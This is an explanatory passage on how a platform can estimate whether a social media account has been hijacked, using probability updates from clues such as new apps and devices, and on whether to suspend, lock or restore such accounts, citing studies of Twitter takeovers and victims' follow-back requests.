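Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 account in 10,000 is hijacked in a given week, and that a post sent from a new app with a link to an unfamiliar site is 200 times as likely to come from an intruder as from the owner. Such a post raises the probability of a takeover from 0.01% to about 2%. If the platform then finds a login from a new device, which is 20 times as likely with an intruder, the probability rises to about 29%. If the owner confirms the login from an old device, the probability falls again.

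Multiplying the evidence like this is correct only if the two clues are independent once we know who is in control. They often aren't, because an owner who buys a new phone may start using a new app on the same day. A well-designed system would treat the new device and the new app as partly the same clue. It would also keep a separate probability that software is posting, since an intruder can type by hand and an owner can use a scheduling program.

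Probabilities still have to be checked against true labels. To check a 29% probability of hijacking, the platform would have to investigate many accounts with that score and see whether about 29 in every 100 had been hijacked. The platform has a big advantage over outside researchers because it can ask the owners and record their answers.

### Suspend the account or give it back?

Suspending a hijacked account shuts out its owner as well as the intruder. If Twitter had suspended every account that sent the spam in the 2013 data, it would have shut out roughly three real users for every fake account it removed. Some of those users, however, may have knowingly joined follower schemes.

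*My religious aunt asked why I was trying to sell her viagra* (2014) surveyed 294 people about hijacked email and social networking accounts. It found that the accounts were often valuable to their owners and that the harm was "concrete and emotional". If a platform permanently suspends a hijacked account, the owner loses it for good. A short suspension can still be justified if the intruder is spreading something dangerous and the owner can't be reached. This may have been the case when Bluesky suspended a reporter's account while the reporter was on holiday in 2026.

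A temporary lock is useful when the platform doesn't yet know what kind of account it has found. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have stopped the retweet accounts in August 2017 by requiring something like phone verification. If so, it stopped most of them overnight without deleting them. A real owner can usually pass such a check, while someone running hundreds of accounts would need many phone numbers. But owners whose phone number or email address is out of date may be unable to get back in.

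The platform also has to make sure its check reaches the account's real owner. An intruder with full control may have changed the email address and phone number, and could then pass the check while the owner fails it. The platform should therefore use contact details from before the takeover, so it needs to know at least roughly when the takeover began.

The platform also needs that date to decide what to undo. Zangerle and Specht report that in 2013 Twitter advised victims to change their password, disconnect outside apps and update the password in the apps they trusted. None of these steps restores lost contacts. They found 20,975 tweets in which victims asked someone to follow them back because the connection had disappeared during the takeover. With a record of each action, a platform could reverse the intruder's follows and unfollows and leave the owner's alone.

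In the 2014 study, 27% of the classified tweets said that the victim had moved to a new account, while only 4% mentioned a new password. The 27% figure may be too high, because the program sometimes put irrelevant tweets in that group. Only 3,236 of the tweets about a new account also said that the owner had deleted the old one or planned to. Many of the other owners may have left the old account under the intruder's control.

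Those victims then had a new account with few followers, perhaps with the same name and photograph as the old one. A detector that relies on account age and connections would mistake the new account for a clone of the stolen one. If the owner reported the stolen account, a platform that relied on those signals could suspend the victim's new account and leave the stolen one active.
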